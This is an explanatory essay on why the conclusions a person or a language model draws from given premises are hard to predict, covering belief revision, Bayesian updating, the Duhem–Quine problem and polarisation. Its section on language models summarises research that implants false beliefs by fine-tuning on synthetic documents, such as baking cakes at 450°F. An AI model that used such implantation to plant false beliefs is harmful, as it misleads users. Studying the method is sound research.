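# Why it is hard to predict which conclusions a person or a learned system will draw from given premises, and the part played by motivated reasoning

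## What it would take to predict a conclusion from premises

Reasoning starts from statements that a person already accepts and ends in a change of belief, and the change is often hard to forecast even for an observer who knows all of the statements. Take two residents of a city, Anna and Ben, whose council is thinking of charging cars to enter the centre. Both accept three statements:

1. The council should adopt any measure that cuts air pollution in the centre and pays for itself.
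2. The charge would cut air pollution in the centre.
3. The charge would pay for itself.

Anna combines the three statements and concludes that the council should adopt the charge. Ben combines them too, but then thinks of the night-shift nurses who would have to pay to reach the hospital. He concludes that the council should not adopt the charge and that the first statement was too sweeping. Neither has made a logical mistake. To predict who would reach which conclusion, an observer would have needed to know more than that both had accepted the three statements.

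A premise is a statement that reasoning starts from, and a conclusion is the belief it ends in. A reasoner's belief set consists of the statements they accept at a given time, any of which can serve as a premise. Anna and Ben both accept the three statements, but their belief sets differ elsewhere, since Ben's includes something about nurses. Prediction is therefore difficult partly because the stated premises are never all the premises a reasoner has. Even a complete list would not remove the difficulty, because of what logic is about.

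### Implication and inference

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) distinguishes implication from inference, which ordinary talk about "what follows" conflates. Implication is a relation between statements in which the last must be true if the others are. The three statements about the charge imply Anna's verdict, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought about them. Inference is a change in what a reasoner believes, made at a particular time and for reasons. Logic is a theory of implication, so it leaves open what anyone will or should come to believe.

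Logicians blur the difference when they call their patterns "rules of inference". The best-known pattern is modus ponens, in which q follows from "p" and "if p then q". Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, gave two reasons why no rule for changing beliefs corresponds to it. Modus ponens holds without exception, but a person who believes "p" and "if p then q" may find q absurd, and then does better to stop believing one of the two than to start believing q. Ben did this when he gave up the first statement, and philosophers call the general process belief revision. Even when q is not absurd, it may not be worth believing. Every belief implies endlessly many others, such as "the charge would pay for itself or the moon is made of cheese", and a finite mind that stored them all would have no room for anything useful. Harman therefore distinguished explicit beliefs from implicit ones, such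 as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, which a person can be said to hold without ever having had the thought. He held that principles of inference concern explicit beliefs.

Harman also allowed exceptions to the weaker rule that a person's beliefs should not contradict each other. Someone who finds a contradiction and sees no easy way to fix it may reasonably leave it alone and avoid reasoning from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out the standard example, the preface paradox. An author has researched every claim in a book and believes each one, but also believes that at least one is wrong, because books usually contain errors. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet it would be odd to drop any of them. The author's position looks sensible because if a book makes 200 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is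 about 13%.

Harman's discussion of a Lewis Carroll story bears most directly on prediction. A tortoise accepts statements A and B but refuses to accept Z, which they imply. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept a further statement, "if A and B, then Z", but it still refuses Z. He adds another conditional that includes the new statement, with the same result, and so on without end. Harman agreed with the usual moral, that a reasoner needs a readiness to draw the conclusion as well as premises. He denied only that this readiness has any special connection with logic. A forecaster therefore cannot be sure that the tortoise will accept Z just from knowing which other statements it accepts, however many there are.

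Many philosophers think Harman made the gap too wide. Their dispute with him is about how people ought to reason, and they look for what John MacFarlane calls a bridge principle, a general rule linking the fact that premises imply a conclusion to what a reasoner should believe. The crudest candidate, "believe whatever your beliefs imply", fails because of the objections above. Under Hartry Field's more careful version, a person who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe the premises while failing to believe the conclusion. That seems right, but Anna satisfies it by adding the conclusion and Ben satisfies it by dropping a premise. The principle avoids Harman's objection because it allows either response, and for the same reason it is little help in predicting which response a person will have.

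Feldman (1989), in a review of Harman's *Change in View*, defended a different bridge principle, that people should believe the obvious consequences of what they believe. Harman had objected that any proof can be cut into obvious steps, so the principle would commit people to every consequence of their beliefs. Feldman replied that this does not follow. Suppose P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, but P does not obviously imply R. Someone who believes P should then believe Q, but until she does, the principle does not require her to believe R. The reply looks sound. It also means that two people who both follow the principle can have reached different points in the same proof.

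Harman did offer rules of his own in *Change in View*. Under his deliberately weak Principle of Immediate Implication, the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply P "can be a reason to believe P". As Feldman summarises the rest, people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true, and when they have to revise their beliefs they should make the smallest change, counting explicit beliefs added and dropped. Counting does not settle what to believe about the charge, because adding Anna's verdict is one change and so is dropping any one of the three statements. Coherence, meaning how well the beliefs explain one another, would have to break the tie, but Feldman complained that Harman never said how to measure it, for instance by the number of explanatory connections or by their proportion. So even if a reader followed the book exactly, no one could use it to predict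 that reader's conclusions.

### Bayes' rule

So far a belief has been something that a person either has or lacks. The main alternative treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it by probability. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim before a piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. In words, Bayes' rule is that the new probability of the claim equals its prior multiplied by how well the claim predicts the evidence, compared with how strongly the reasoner expected that evidence anyway. With H for the claim, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", the formula is:

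P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Let H be the claim that the charge would hurt shops in the centre, and let E be the news that takings fell in a nearby town after it brought in a charge. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that such news would have a probability of 0.6 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. Ben starts with a probability of 0.5 for H, so his new probability is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Anna starts at 0.2, so hers is 0.12 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.43. The news triples the odds of H for both of them, but Ben now thinks the damage likely and Anna still thinks it unlikely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, when people agree on the likelihoods, any remaining dispute about what the evidence shows comes from the probabilities they held before it.

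The formula is only arithmetic. Conditionalisation is the further claim that a reasoner who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt P(H | E) as their new degree of belief in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as a requirement of rationality. Unlike modus ponens, it is a rule about inference in Harman's sense. If people followed it, a forecaster who knew their priors and likelihoods could calculate their conclusions exactly.

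The difficulty is obtaining the priors. Harman objected that the method needs a probability for every combination of statements that evidence might bear on, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no statements already have more than a billion combinations. He concluded that finite creatures cannot reason this way except in very special cases. This is a strong objection to Bayes' rule as a description of how people think, but a much weaker one to using it as a standard for judging what they do.

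### Language models and their training data

The question about Anna and Ben also arises for language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It produces an answer by picking one and repeating the calculation. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, so that the words that actually come next in a very large collection of text get higher probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of an international scientific review, developers increasingly look for improvements in such later refinement. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

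A model's training data play roughly the role of a person's premises, and one would like to predict the model's answers from them. The comparison has some experimental support. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then set tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Except for the most blatantly false claims, the models tended to answer as though the claims were true. This is close to what one expects of a person who has accepted a new premise.

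Training data differ from premises, which are statements that somebody accepts. The data are text that other people or programs wrote, and a large collection of it contains novels, errors, jokes and contradictions. A statement's presence in the data is not enough to determine whether a model will repeat it and rely on it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of whether fine-tuning would implant it, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most of their measures. The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

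It is also unclear whether a model has a single set of beliefs to write down. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Putting a claim in the prompt, the text the model responds to, is perhaps closer to giving someone a premise in conversation. Prompted models used the claims in their tasks but often abandoned them when a second model disputed them, much as people drop something they assumed only for the sake of argument.

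Models can also learn a statement and fail to combine it with others. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three fairly small models on altered facts, such as a certain person now being a citizen of Japan. The models gave the new fact 97–100% of the time when asked for it directly. They answered correctly only about 30% of the time when they had to combine it with an old fact without a chain of thought, for instance to name the head of state of that person's country. They were right about half the time when both facts came from their original training.

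Shi argues that this happens because fine-tuning stores the new fact as a word to produce, not in the form that later steps of the calculation use. Many researchers instead take it for a weakness in reasoning. When Shi overwrote the model's internal state at the mention of "that person's country" with its state on reading the new country's name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose in one model from 21–28% to about 54%. This is good evidence that the second step already worked, at least in models of this size.

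Models also fail to draw simpler conclusions. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, likewise attribute the failure to how models encode knowledge, since models they trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations could infer reversed facts they had never seen. Training data can also convey beliefs without stating them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) covers beliefs such as that the speaker is worthless or that the speaker is capable. A list of the statements in the data would therefore include claims the model does not use and omit beliefs it has picked up.

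### What a forecaster would need besides the premises

Four further things would help an observer to predict where a reasoner ends up.

- The observer would need to know which belief yields under conflict, because Ben could have kept his sweeping first statement and begun to doubt the pollution figures.
- It matters which consequences the reasoner looks for at all, since someone who never thinks of the nurses has no reason to turn back.
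- Then there is the weight that the reasoner gives to evidence, which in Bayesian terms comes down to priors and likelihoods.
- And the observer would need to know what the reasoner wants to be true, because a wish for one particular conclusion can change the course of the reasoning, usually without the reasoner noticing, and psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

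## Why the same premises allow several conclusions

Ben could have avoided Anna's verdict on the congestion charge by giving up any of the three statements that led to it. A slightly different example makes the ways out easy to count. Suppose the council brings in the charge, and a year later Anna and Ben share three beliefs about it:

- p: the charge has cut traffic in the centre.
- If p then q: if traffic has fallen, exhaust emissions in the centre have fallen too.
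- If q then r: if exhaust emissions have fallen, the air in the centre is cleaner.

Together, these three beliefs imply r, that the air is cleaner. Then the city publishes measurements showing that the air is no cleaner than before. Anyone who accepts that r is false must accept that at least one of the three beliefs is false. Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction, but each choice leads to a different account of the past year.

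| Belief given up | Did traffic fall (p)? | Did emissions fall (q)? |
|---|---|---|
| p | No | No |
| If p then q | Yes | No |
| If q then r | Yes | Yes |

Someone who gives up p, the claim that traffic fell, still believes that lower emissions would have cleaned the air. Since the air did not get cleaner, they conclude that emissions did not fall either. Someone who gives up "if p then q" can still believe that traffic fell but must conclude that emissions did not, perhaps because the drivers who stayed away had the cleanest cars. Someone who gives up "if q then r" can believe that both traffic and emissions fell, and will look for another source of pollution, such as wood stoves. These revisions would probably lead to different policies, respectively a higher charge, a charge that depends on the engine, and a rule about stoves.

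Each repair drops exactly one belief, so none is smaller than the others. The same holds for longer chains. A starting belief and n conditionals make n + 1 beliefs, so if the last statement in the chain turns out to be false, there are n + 1 smallest repairs. Each breaks the chain at a different place, and the statements before the break stay true while those after it become false. With ten conditionals, ten of the eleven repairs keep the starting belief, but only one keeps the second-to-last statement.

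### The theory of belief revision

In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed a formal theory of such repairs, called the AGM model after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the model's three kinds of change. Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing. Contraction removes a statement and any others that must go so that the remaining beliefs don't imply it. Revision adds a statement and keeps the result consistent. The standard way to revise is to remove the negation of the new statement by contraction, then add the new statement by expansion, so Anna must stop believing r before she adds that r is false.

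Contraction proceeds in three steps.

1. Find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of the beliefs that does not imply r and is as large as possible, so that putting back any missing belief would bring r back. Anna's three beliefs have three remainders, each consisting of two beliefs.
2. Apply a selection function, which picks the remainders most worth keeping. It may pick one, several or all of them.
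3. Keep only the beliefs that all the selected remainders have in common.

If the function selects one remainder, Anna gets one of the repairs in the table. If it selects the two that contain p, she keeps p, suspends judgement on both conditionals and has no view about emissions. If it selects all three, they share no premise, so she keeps only the news. The three remainders allow seven selections, each with a different result.

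The original AGM model is more idealised than this. Its belief sets contain everything that their members imply, so q counts as a belief in its own right, not just something Anna worked out from p. This allows a fourth outcome, in which traffic did not fall but emissions did. Logicians use the term belief base for a list of only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently of the others.

The difference matters for prediction, as an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Anna believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Ben believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both sets of beliefs. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Anna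 still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Ben now expects her not to. Asking them beforehand only what they believed would have revealed no difference between them.

The theory also includes postulates, which are conditions that a reasonable contraction should meet. For instance, it should remove the statement it is meant to remove, and it should change nothing if the reasoner did not believe that statement. Logicians have proved, for closed sets and for belief bases, that an operation meets a short list of such postulates exactly when some selection function produces it. Because any selection function will do, a forecaster who knew that Anna satisfied all the postulates for belief bases still could not rule out any of the seven possible results.

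Logicians disagree about which postulates belong on the list. The most disputed postulate for closed sets is Recovery, under which a person who removes a belief and then puts it back regains everything lost with it. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery would restore the belief in both the son and the daughter, which seems wrong.

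### Entrenchment

A selection function can be quite disorderly, so Gärdenfors proposed that it should be guided by a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how unwilling the reasoner is to give up a belief when something has to go. The least entrenched beliefs go first. A belief can be no more entrenched than any belief it implies, because nobody can consistently keep the former while rejecting the latter. Gärdenfors thought the beliefs with the most explanatory power should rank highest, so a law of nature should usually outrank a single fact.

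If Anna ranks "if q then r" lowest, she gives it up and concludes that traffic and emissions both fell. If two beliefs tie for lowest, she drops both, so the result is still definite. This suggests an objection to the idea that premises leave the conclusion open, because the result is determinate once the reasoner has an entrenchment ordering.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the ordering is not one of the premises. Ben can share Anna's three beliefs, accept the same measurements and still rank "if p then q" lowest. The formal rules for entrenchment do not determine whose ranking is better, because none of the three beliefs implies another. Gärdenfors's preference for explanatory power might count against p, which is a single fact, but it does not obviously favour either conditional over the other.

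Adding the ordering to the premises would not help much. If Anna accepted a further statement, "the link between emissions and air quality is the first thing to doubt", it would be one more belief that she could give up. Even if she kept it, she would still need a readiness to act on it, which Carroll's tortoise lacked.

A forecaster could instead try to infer the ordering from what Anna gave up in earlier conflicts, which is sensible if her ordering is stable. The basic AGM model does not guarantee this, because it combines a belief set and a piece of news into a new belief set but does not produce a new ordering to use next time. Researchers still debate how best to represent repeated changes.

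Anna could also refuse to believe the news. AGM revision always accepts new information, but later models relax this. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, the reasoner protects certain beliefs and rejects any report that conflicts with them. If Anna were sure enough of her three beliefs, she could conclude that the monitoring station was faulty. Including this option, there are n + 2 ways to resolve a conflict between a chain of n conditionals and new information.

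### The Duhem–Quine problem

Scientists face the same choice when a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that they can test hypotheses only in groups. To derive a prediction, a physicist combines a hypothesis with many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the hypotheses or assumptions is wrong, but not which.

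The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells one of Duhem's examples, Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle hypothesis, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. Physicists who cared enough about the hypothesis could have kept it by changing those assumptions.

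When observations contradicted Newton's theory, astronomers in one case revised a different assumption and in another replaced the theory itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. It did not exist, and the orbit was explained only when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Someone who had watched the search for Neptune could have predicted that astronomers would propose another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but not that they would end up replacing Newton's theory.

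In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the point from physics to all beliefs. He compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if a person makes drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, for instance by dismissing an awkward observation as a hallucination. He also argued that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic.

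Quine thought that people revising their beliefs tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible and to prefer simple systems. Someone whose experience conflicts with the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street will therefore normally give up that belief rather than revise physics. These tendencies make many everyday revisions easy to predict, but they do not settle Anna's case, where the three repairs are equally small and about equally simple. Verhaegh writes in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine eventually concluded that nobody had a general measure of conservatism or simplicity, or a scale for weighing one against the other. Quine wrote that there was "no hope of a mechanical procedure for optimum hypothesizing".

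Elliott Sober objected that scientists usually know which belief is at fault. A woman who takes a pregnancy test relies on assumptions about how the test works, but she has good independent reasons for them, and one result should not change her view of the test's reliability. Verhaegh replies that Quine's thesis concerns only what logic can determine, and that other reasons may well favour one revision. Both points seem right, and Sober's is useful to a forecaster because revisions are easier to predict when everyone has good separate evidence for all but one of the beliefs involved.

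Adolf Grünbaum objected that dropping an assumption may not be enough. To keep a hypothesis after a failed prediction, scientists need new assumptions that, together with the hypothesis, imply what they observed. He saw no guarantee that such assumptions exist unless scientists may also change what their words mean, in which case someone could save the claim that buttermilk is highly toxic by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Quine conceded in a 1962 letter that his thesis was probably trivial. Grünbaum's demand may reduce the number of repairs available to Anna. Giving up "if q then r" restores consistency, but it does not explain why the air is no cleaner. If she finds no stoves or other source, she may have to try a different repair.

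Larry Laudan accepted that people are psychologically able to keep any belief whatever the evidence, but he denied that anyone had shown that doing so is always rational. He thought the psychological claim by itself had no interesting consequences for the theory of knowledge. It does matter for prediction, because a forecaster wants to know what people will do even when they are unreasonable. Laudan proposed that principles of good reasoning narrow the choice of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty with this proposal, which is that on Quine's picture those principles are themselves beliefs that people can revise.

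### Moore's reversal

In all these cases an observation forces the revision, but an argument can also do so if its conclusion is hard enough to believe. A sceptic might argue that the English philosopher G. E. Moore cannot rule out that he is dreaming, and that if he cannot rule this out, he does not know that he is holding a pencil. Moore answered that he was more certain that he knew about the pencil than he was of the sceptic's premises, so he rejected the premises. Philosophers describe this move by saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p".

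In probability theory, the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as all its premises being true together. Suppose Anna gives two premises a probability of 0.9 each. The probability that both are true is then at least 0.8, so she cannot consistently give the conclusion a probability of 0.05. She can raise the probability of the conclusion, lower the probabilities of the premises, or do some of both, and probability theory does not determine which.

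Someone who doubts a conclusion can reasonably reject a premise if her reasons for doubt don't depend on the premises and are stronger than her reasons for believing the weakest of them. A well-known false proof that 1 = 2 hides a division by zero. A reader is right to reject it before finding the mistake, because the evidence that 1 and 2 differ is far better than the evidence that each line of an unfamiliar proof is sound. Rejecting the premises would be a mistake in the birthday problem, where the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday is slightly over a half. Many people find this absurd, but their only reason is a hunch about coincidences, which is weaker than the evidence that birthdays are spread roughly evenly over the year and that the multiplication is correct.

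The reversal also fails if the argument explains away the grounds for doubt. People once thought they had an excellent reason to deny that the Earth moves, because nobody feels it moving. But a steadily moving Earth would feel the same as a still one, so the reason carries no weight. Moore's own case remains contested for the same reason. The sceptic claims that a vivid dream would contain a pencil too, and if so, Moore's experience of the pencil cannot show that he is awake. Moore's defenders can answer that the sceptic's principle about what knowledge requires is only a philosophical intuition, and a much weaker one than the conviction that people know about pencils.

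Philosophers who have studied the same arguments still disagree. Thomas Kelly holds that when a judgement about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, one should keep the judgement and give up the principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes this, along with the Moorean idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. We therefore cannot reliably predict whether a philosopher is a sceptic from knowing that they think the sceptic's argument is valid. People can also reverse an argument simply because they dislike its conclusion, and their reversal has exactly the same form as one made for philosophical reasons.

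### Consequences that nobody draws

People often fail to notice that their beliefs conflict because they have not worked out what those beliefs imply. The AGM model excludes this possibility by assuming that a belief set contains all its own consequences. Philosophers call a reasoner with such beliefs logically omniscient, and they call the difficulty of describing real reasoners without this assumption the problem of logical omniscience. Isaac Levi defended the assumption by reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, rather than what they actually believe. On this reading, the model can still serve as a standard for reasoning, but a forecaster needs to know what people actually believe.

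Nobody draws every consequence of their beliefs, and Harman's worry about filling the mind with trivial ones is only part of the reason. Even a reasoner who cared about a single question might be unable to find out whether their beliefs answer it. The simplest version of this difficulty arises in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A set of beliefs is consistent if each basic statement can be marked true or false in a way that makes all the beliefs true. Logicians call the problem of finding out whether such a marking exists the satisfiability problem. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n basic statements. For 100 statements that is about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all.

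There may be a better method than trying every case, but Stephen Cook's 1971 proof that satisfiability is NP-complete gives strong reason to doubt that any method is fast in all cases. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding out whether beliefs imply a conclusion is just as hard, because it requires finding out whether the beliefs could all be true while the conclusion is false.

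Cook's result concerns the worst cases. Anna can check her chain link by link however long it is, and computer programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with many statements. When somebody overlooks a consequence three steps away, the explanation is therefore something more ordinary than NP-completeness, such as lack of interest or attention.

First-order logic, which adds the words "all" and "some" and can describe relations between things, has a stricter limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that it is undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. A systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the conclusion follows, but may go on forever if it does not. A reasoner who has searched for a long time without success cannot in general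 tell whether to continue, and more computing power does not remove this limit.

Since people have to stop reasoning somewhere, their conclusions depend on which consequences they look for and in what order. Suppose that, before the city publishes its measurements, Anna and Ben hold the three beliefs about traffic and also believe that hospital admissions for asthma have not fallen, and that if they have not fallen, the air is no cleaner. The five beliefs cannot all be true, but neither Anna nor Ben has noticed. When asked whether the air is cleaner, Anna thinks of the traffic first, follows the chain and answers yes, while Ben thinks of the hospital admissions first and answers no. Both reason validly, but each stops after reaching an answer.

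The original AGM model cannot describe this situation. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so there is only one inconsistent closed belief set, which contains every statement in the language. Anna and Ben would therefore hold the same beliefs, including both that the air is cleaner and that it is not. Belief bases do better because they allow many different inconsistent sets, but the forecaster still needs to know which beliefs each person starts with.

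The order in which news arrives can also matter. AGM revision always accepts the latest report, so two people who hear that the air is cleaner and that it is not, but in opposite orders, end up with opposite beliefs.

### Doubt in long arguments

A reasoner who follows an argument to its end and finds no mistake may still reasonably decline to believe the conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 0.95 probability of being correct. The probability that all ten are correct is about 0.60. With fourteen steps, it falls below one half.

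The figure of 0.60 is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, because the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is faulty. If the conclusion has a probability of 0.3 when the argument is faulty, its total probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the steps may not be independent, the lower bound for ten steps at 0.95 falls to 0.50, since in the worst case the ten 5% risks never overlap.

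Small differences of opinion about the steps grow in the same way. Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.90 can only be sure that the conclusion's probability is at least about 0.35. Two people might both call every step "very likely" and still reach opposite conclusions.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defended a more general distrust of arguments. A friend had complained to him that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they don't accept an unpopular or inconvenient conclusion even when the argument for it is valid. Alexander at first agreed, but then decided that it would be terrible if people had this skill. He expected that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person. If such a person accepted every argument they could not refute, they would end up believing whatever the cleverest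 speaker wanted them to.

Bayes' rule shows when this distrust is justified. Suppose a novice gives a claim a prior probability of 0.1 and, if the claim is true, has a 90% chance of hearing an argument for it that seems convincing. If that chance is still 80% when the claim is false, hearing such an argument should raise the novice's probability only to about 0.11. An expert with the same prior sees through most bad arguments. If the expert's chance is also 90% when the claim is true but only 10% when it is false, hearing a convincing argument should raise the expert's probability to 0.5. The novice and the expert can therefore find the same argument equally convincing and both be right to respond so differently.

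There are good objections to making this distrust of long arguments a general habit. It protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and people acquired many of those beliefs by trusting somebody else's argument. Doubt also accumulates over the steps of arguments for familiar beliefs, so someone who counts the steps only when the conclusion is strange is objecting to the strangeness rather than the length. For example, the argument that a common medicine works is also long, since it depends on chemistry, clinical trials and statistics, although few patients see it written out.

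Length is also less of a problem when people can check the steps. If a mathematical proof has a hundred steps, each with a 0.999 chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is about 0.90, and further checking can raise that. Separate arguments for the same conclusion also help. If two independent arguments each have a 0.60 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.84.

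This distrust of arguments therefore makes most sense in subjects where a person cannot tell good arguments from bad or check them independently. Alexander suggested that he might only be describing compartmentalisation, the habit of keeping conclusions reached in one area from affecting beliefs in others. A forecaster would need to know which areas a person keeps separate, and the person may never have put that into words.

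## How unbiased reasoners can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence

Two people who disagree can read the same evidence and end up disagreeing more, which psychologists call belief polarisation. This can happen even when both reason well, because the same evidence shouldn't always move everyone's beliefs in the same direction. Many psychologists have assumed that it should and have therefore treated polarisation as proof of bad reasoning, but the results of the experiment that made it famous have several explanations that don't involve bad reasoning.

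### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students saw a card with the result, then a longer account of the method with criticisms and replies. They rated how well each study had been done and how far their own views had moved, on scales from −8 to +8.

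Each group gave the study that agreed with it a higher rating for quality. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points above the other one, and opponents rated it 1.8 points below. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Still, the students took some account of unwelcome results. After reading only the card that reported no deterrence, supporters said they had moved 0.7 points against capital punishment, and opponents 0.9 points.

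The main reason to doubt these figures is that people reported their own change in attitude. Someone who says "I am now even more opposed" may be expressing loyalty to their side, or may misremember how opposed they were an hour ago. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation over capital punishment when they asked people to report their change, but not when they compared attitudes measured before and after. The original experiment also had no group that spent the time thinking about capital punishment without reading anything, so it cannot show that the evidence caused the change.

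Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who move from neutral to moderate. Only the first group is polarising in the usual sense. They found that mixed evidence does polarise some people in this way, but infrequently. The lopsided ratings have held up better, since Miller and colleagues also found that people judged essays on two controversial issues largely by whether they agreed with them.

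### Judging a study by its result

Lord and colleagues thought it acceptable to judge a study partly by its findings. For example, a report that a herb cures cancer deserves more suspicion than a report that it has no effect. They thought the mistake was to discount a study because it conflicted with a belief, and then to become more confident in that belief because of the remaining evidence.

Scientists, too, rate a study more highly when its result fits what they already believe. Koehler examined this habit in *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality* (1993), and Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, cite him in support of what they call a general consensus that it can be rational. To see why, suppose that half of all studies of deterrence are sound and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half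 are worthless and get it right 50% of the time. A supporter of capital punishment who gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 should think a study 60% likely to be sound if it found deterrence, but only 34% likely if it found none. For an opponent who gives deterrence a probability of 0.2, the two percentages are reversed.

If both readers see one study of each kind, however, neither should change their view, because the two results are equally strong and cancel out. Unbiased readers would therefore produce lopsided ratings like those of the Stanford students, but the ratings alone do not explain why anyone would polarise. To polarise, the readers must also disagree about something else.

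### A newspaper that may be captured

Suppose Anna and Ben both give even odds that a local politician is corrupt. Then a newspaper accuses her of taking bribes. The paper may be fair, or it may have fallen under the control of her enemies, some building firms that want a politician they can bribe and so attack her mostly if she is honest. Anna and Ben agree on how probable an accusation would be in each case:

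| | If she is corrupt | If she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fair paper | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Captured paper | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They disagree only about the paper. Anna thinks the probability that it is captured is 0.1, and Ben thinks it is 0.9. For Anna, the probability of an accusation is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 if the politician is corrupt and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 if she is honest. By Bayes' rule, her probability of corruption rises from 0.5 to 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.76. For Ben, the probabilities of an accusation are 0.35 and 0.56, so his probability of corruption falls from 0.5 to 0.35 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.38.

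Neither of them wants the politician to be guilty or innocent, and neither has made a mistake. The accusation counts against her for anyone who puts the probability of capture below two-thirds, and in her favour for anyone who puts it higher. A second, independent accusation would move their estimates further apart, to about 0.89 and 0.31. They would probably come to agree if they counted accusations for long enough, because each of the four cases in the table produces them at a different rate. But few readers keep count, and people often have to form an opinion after one or two reports.

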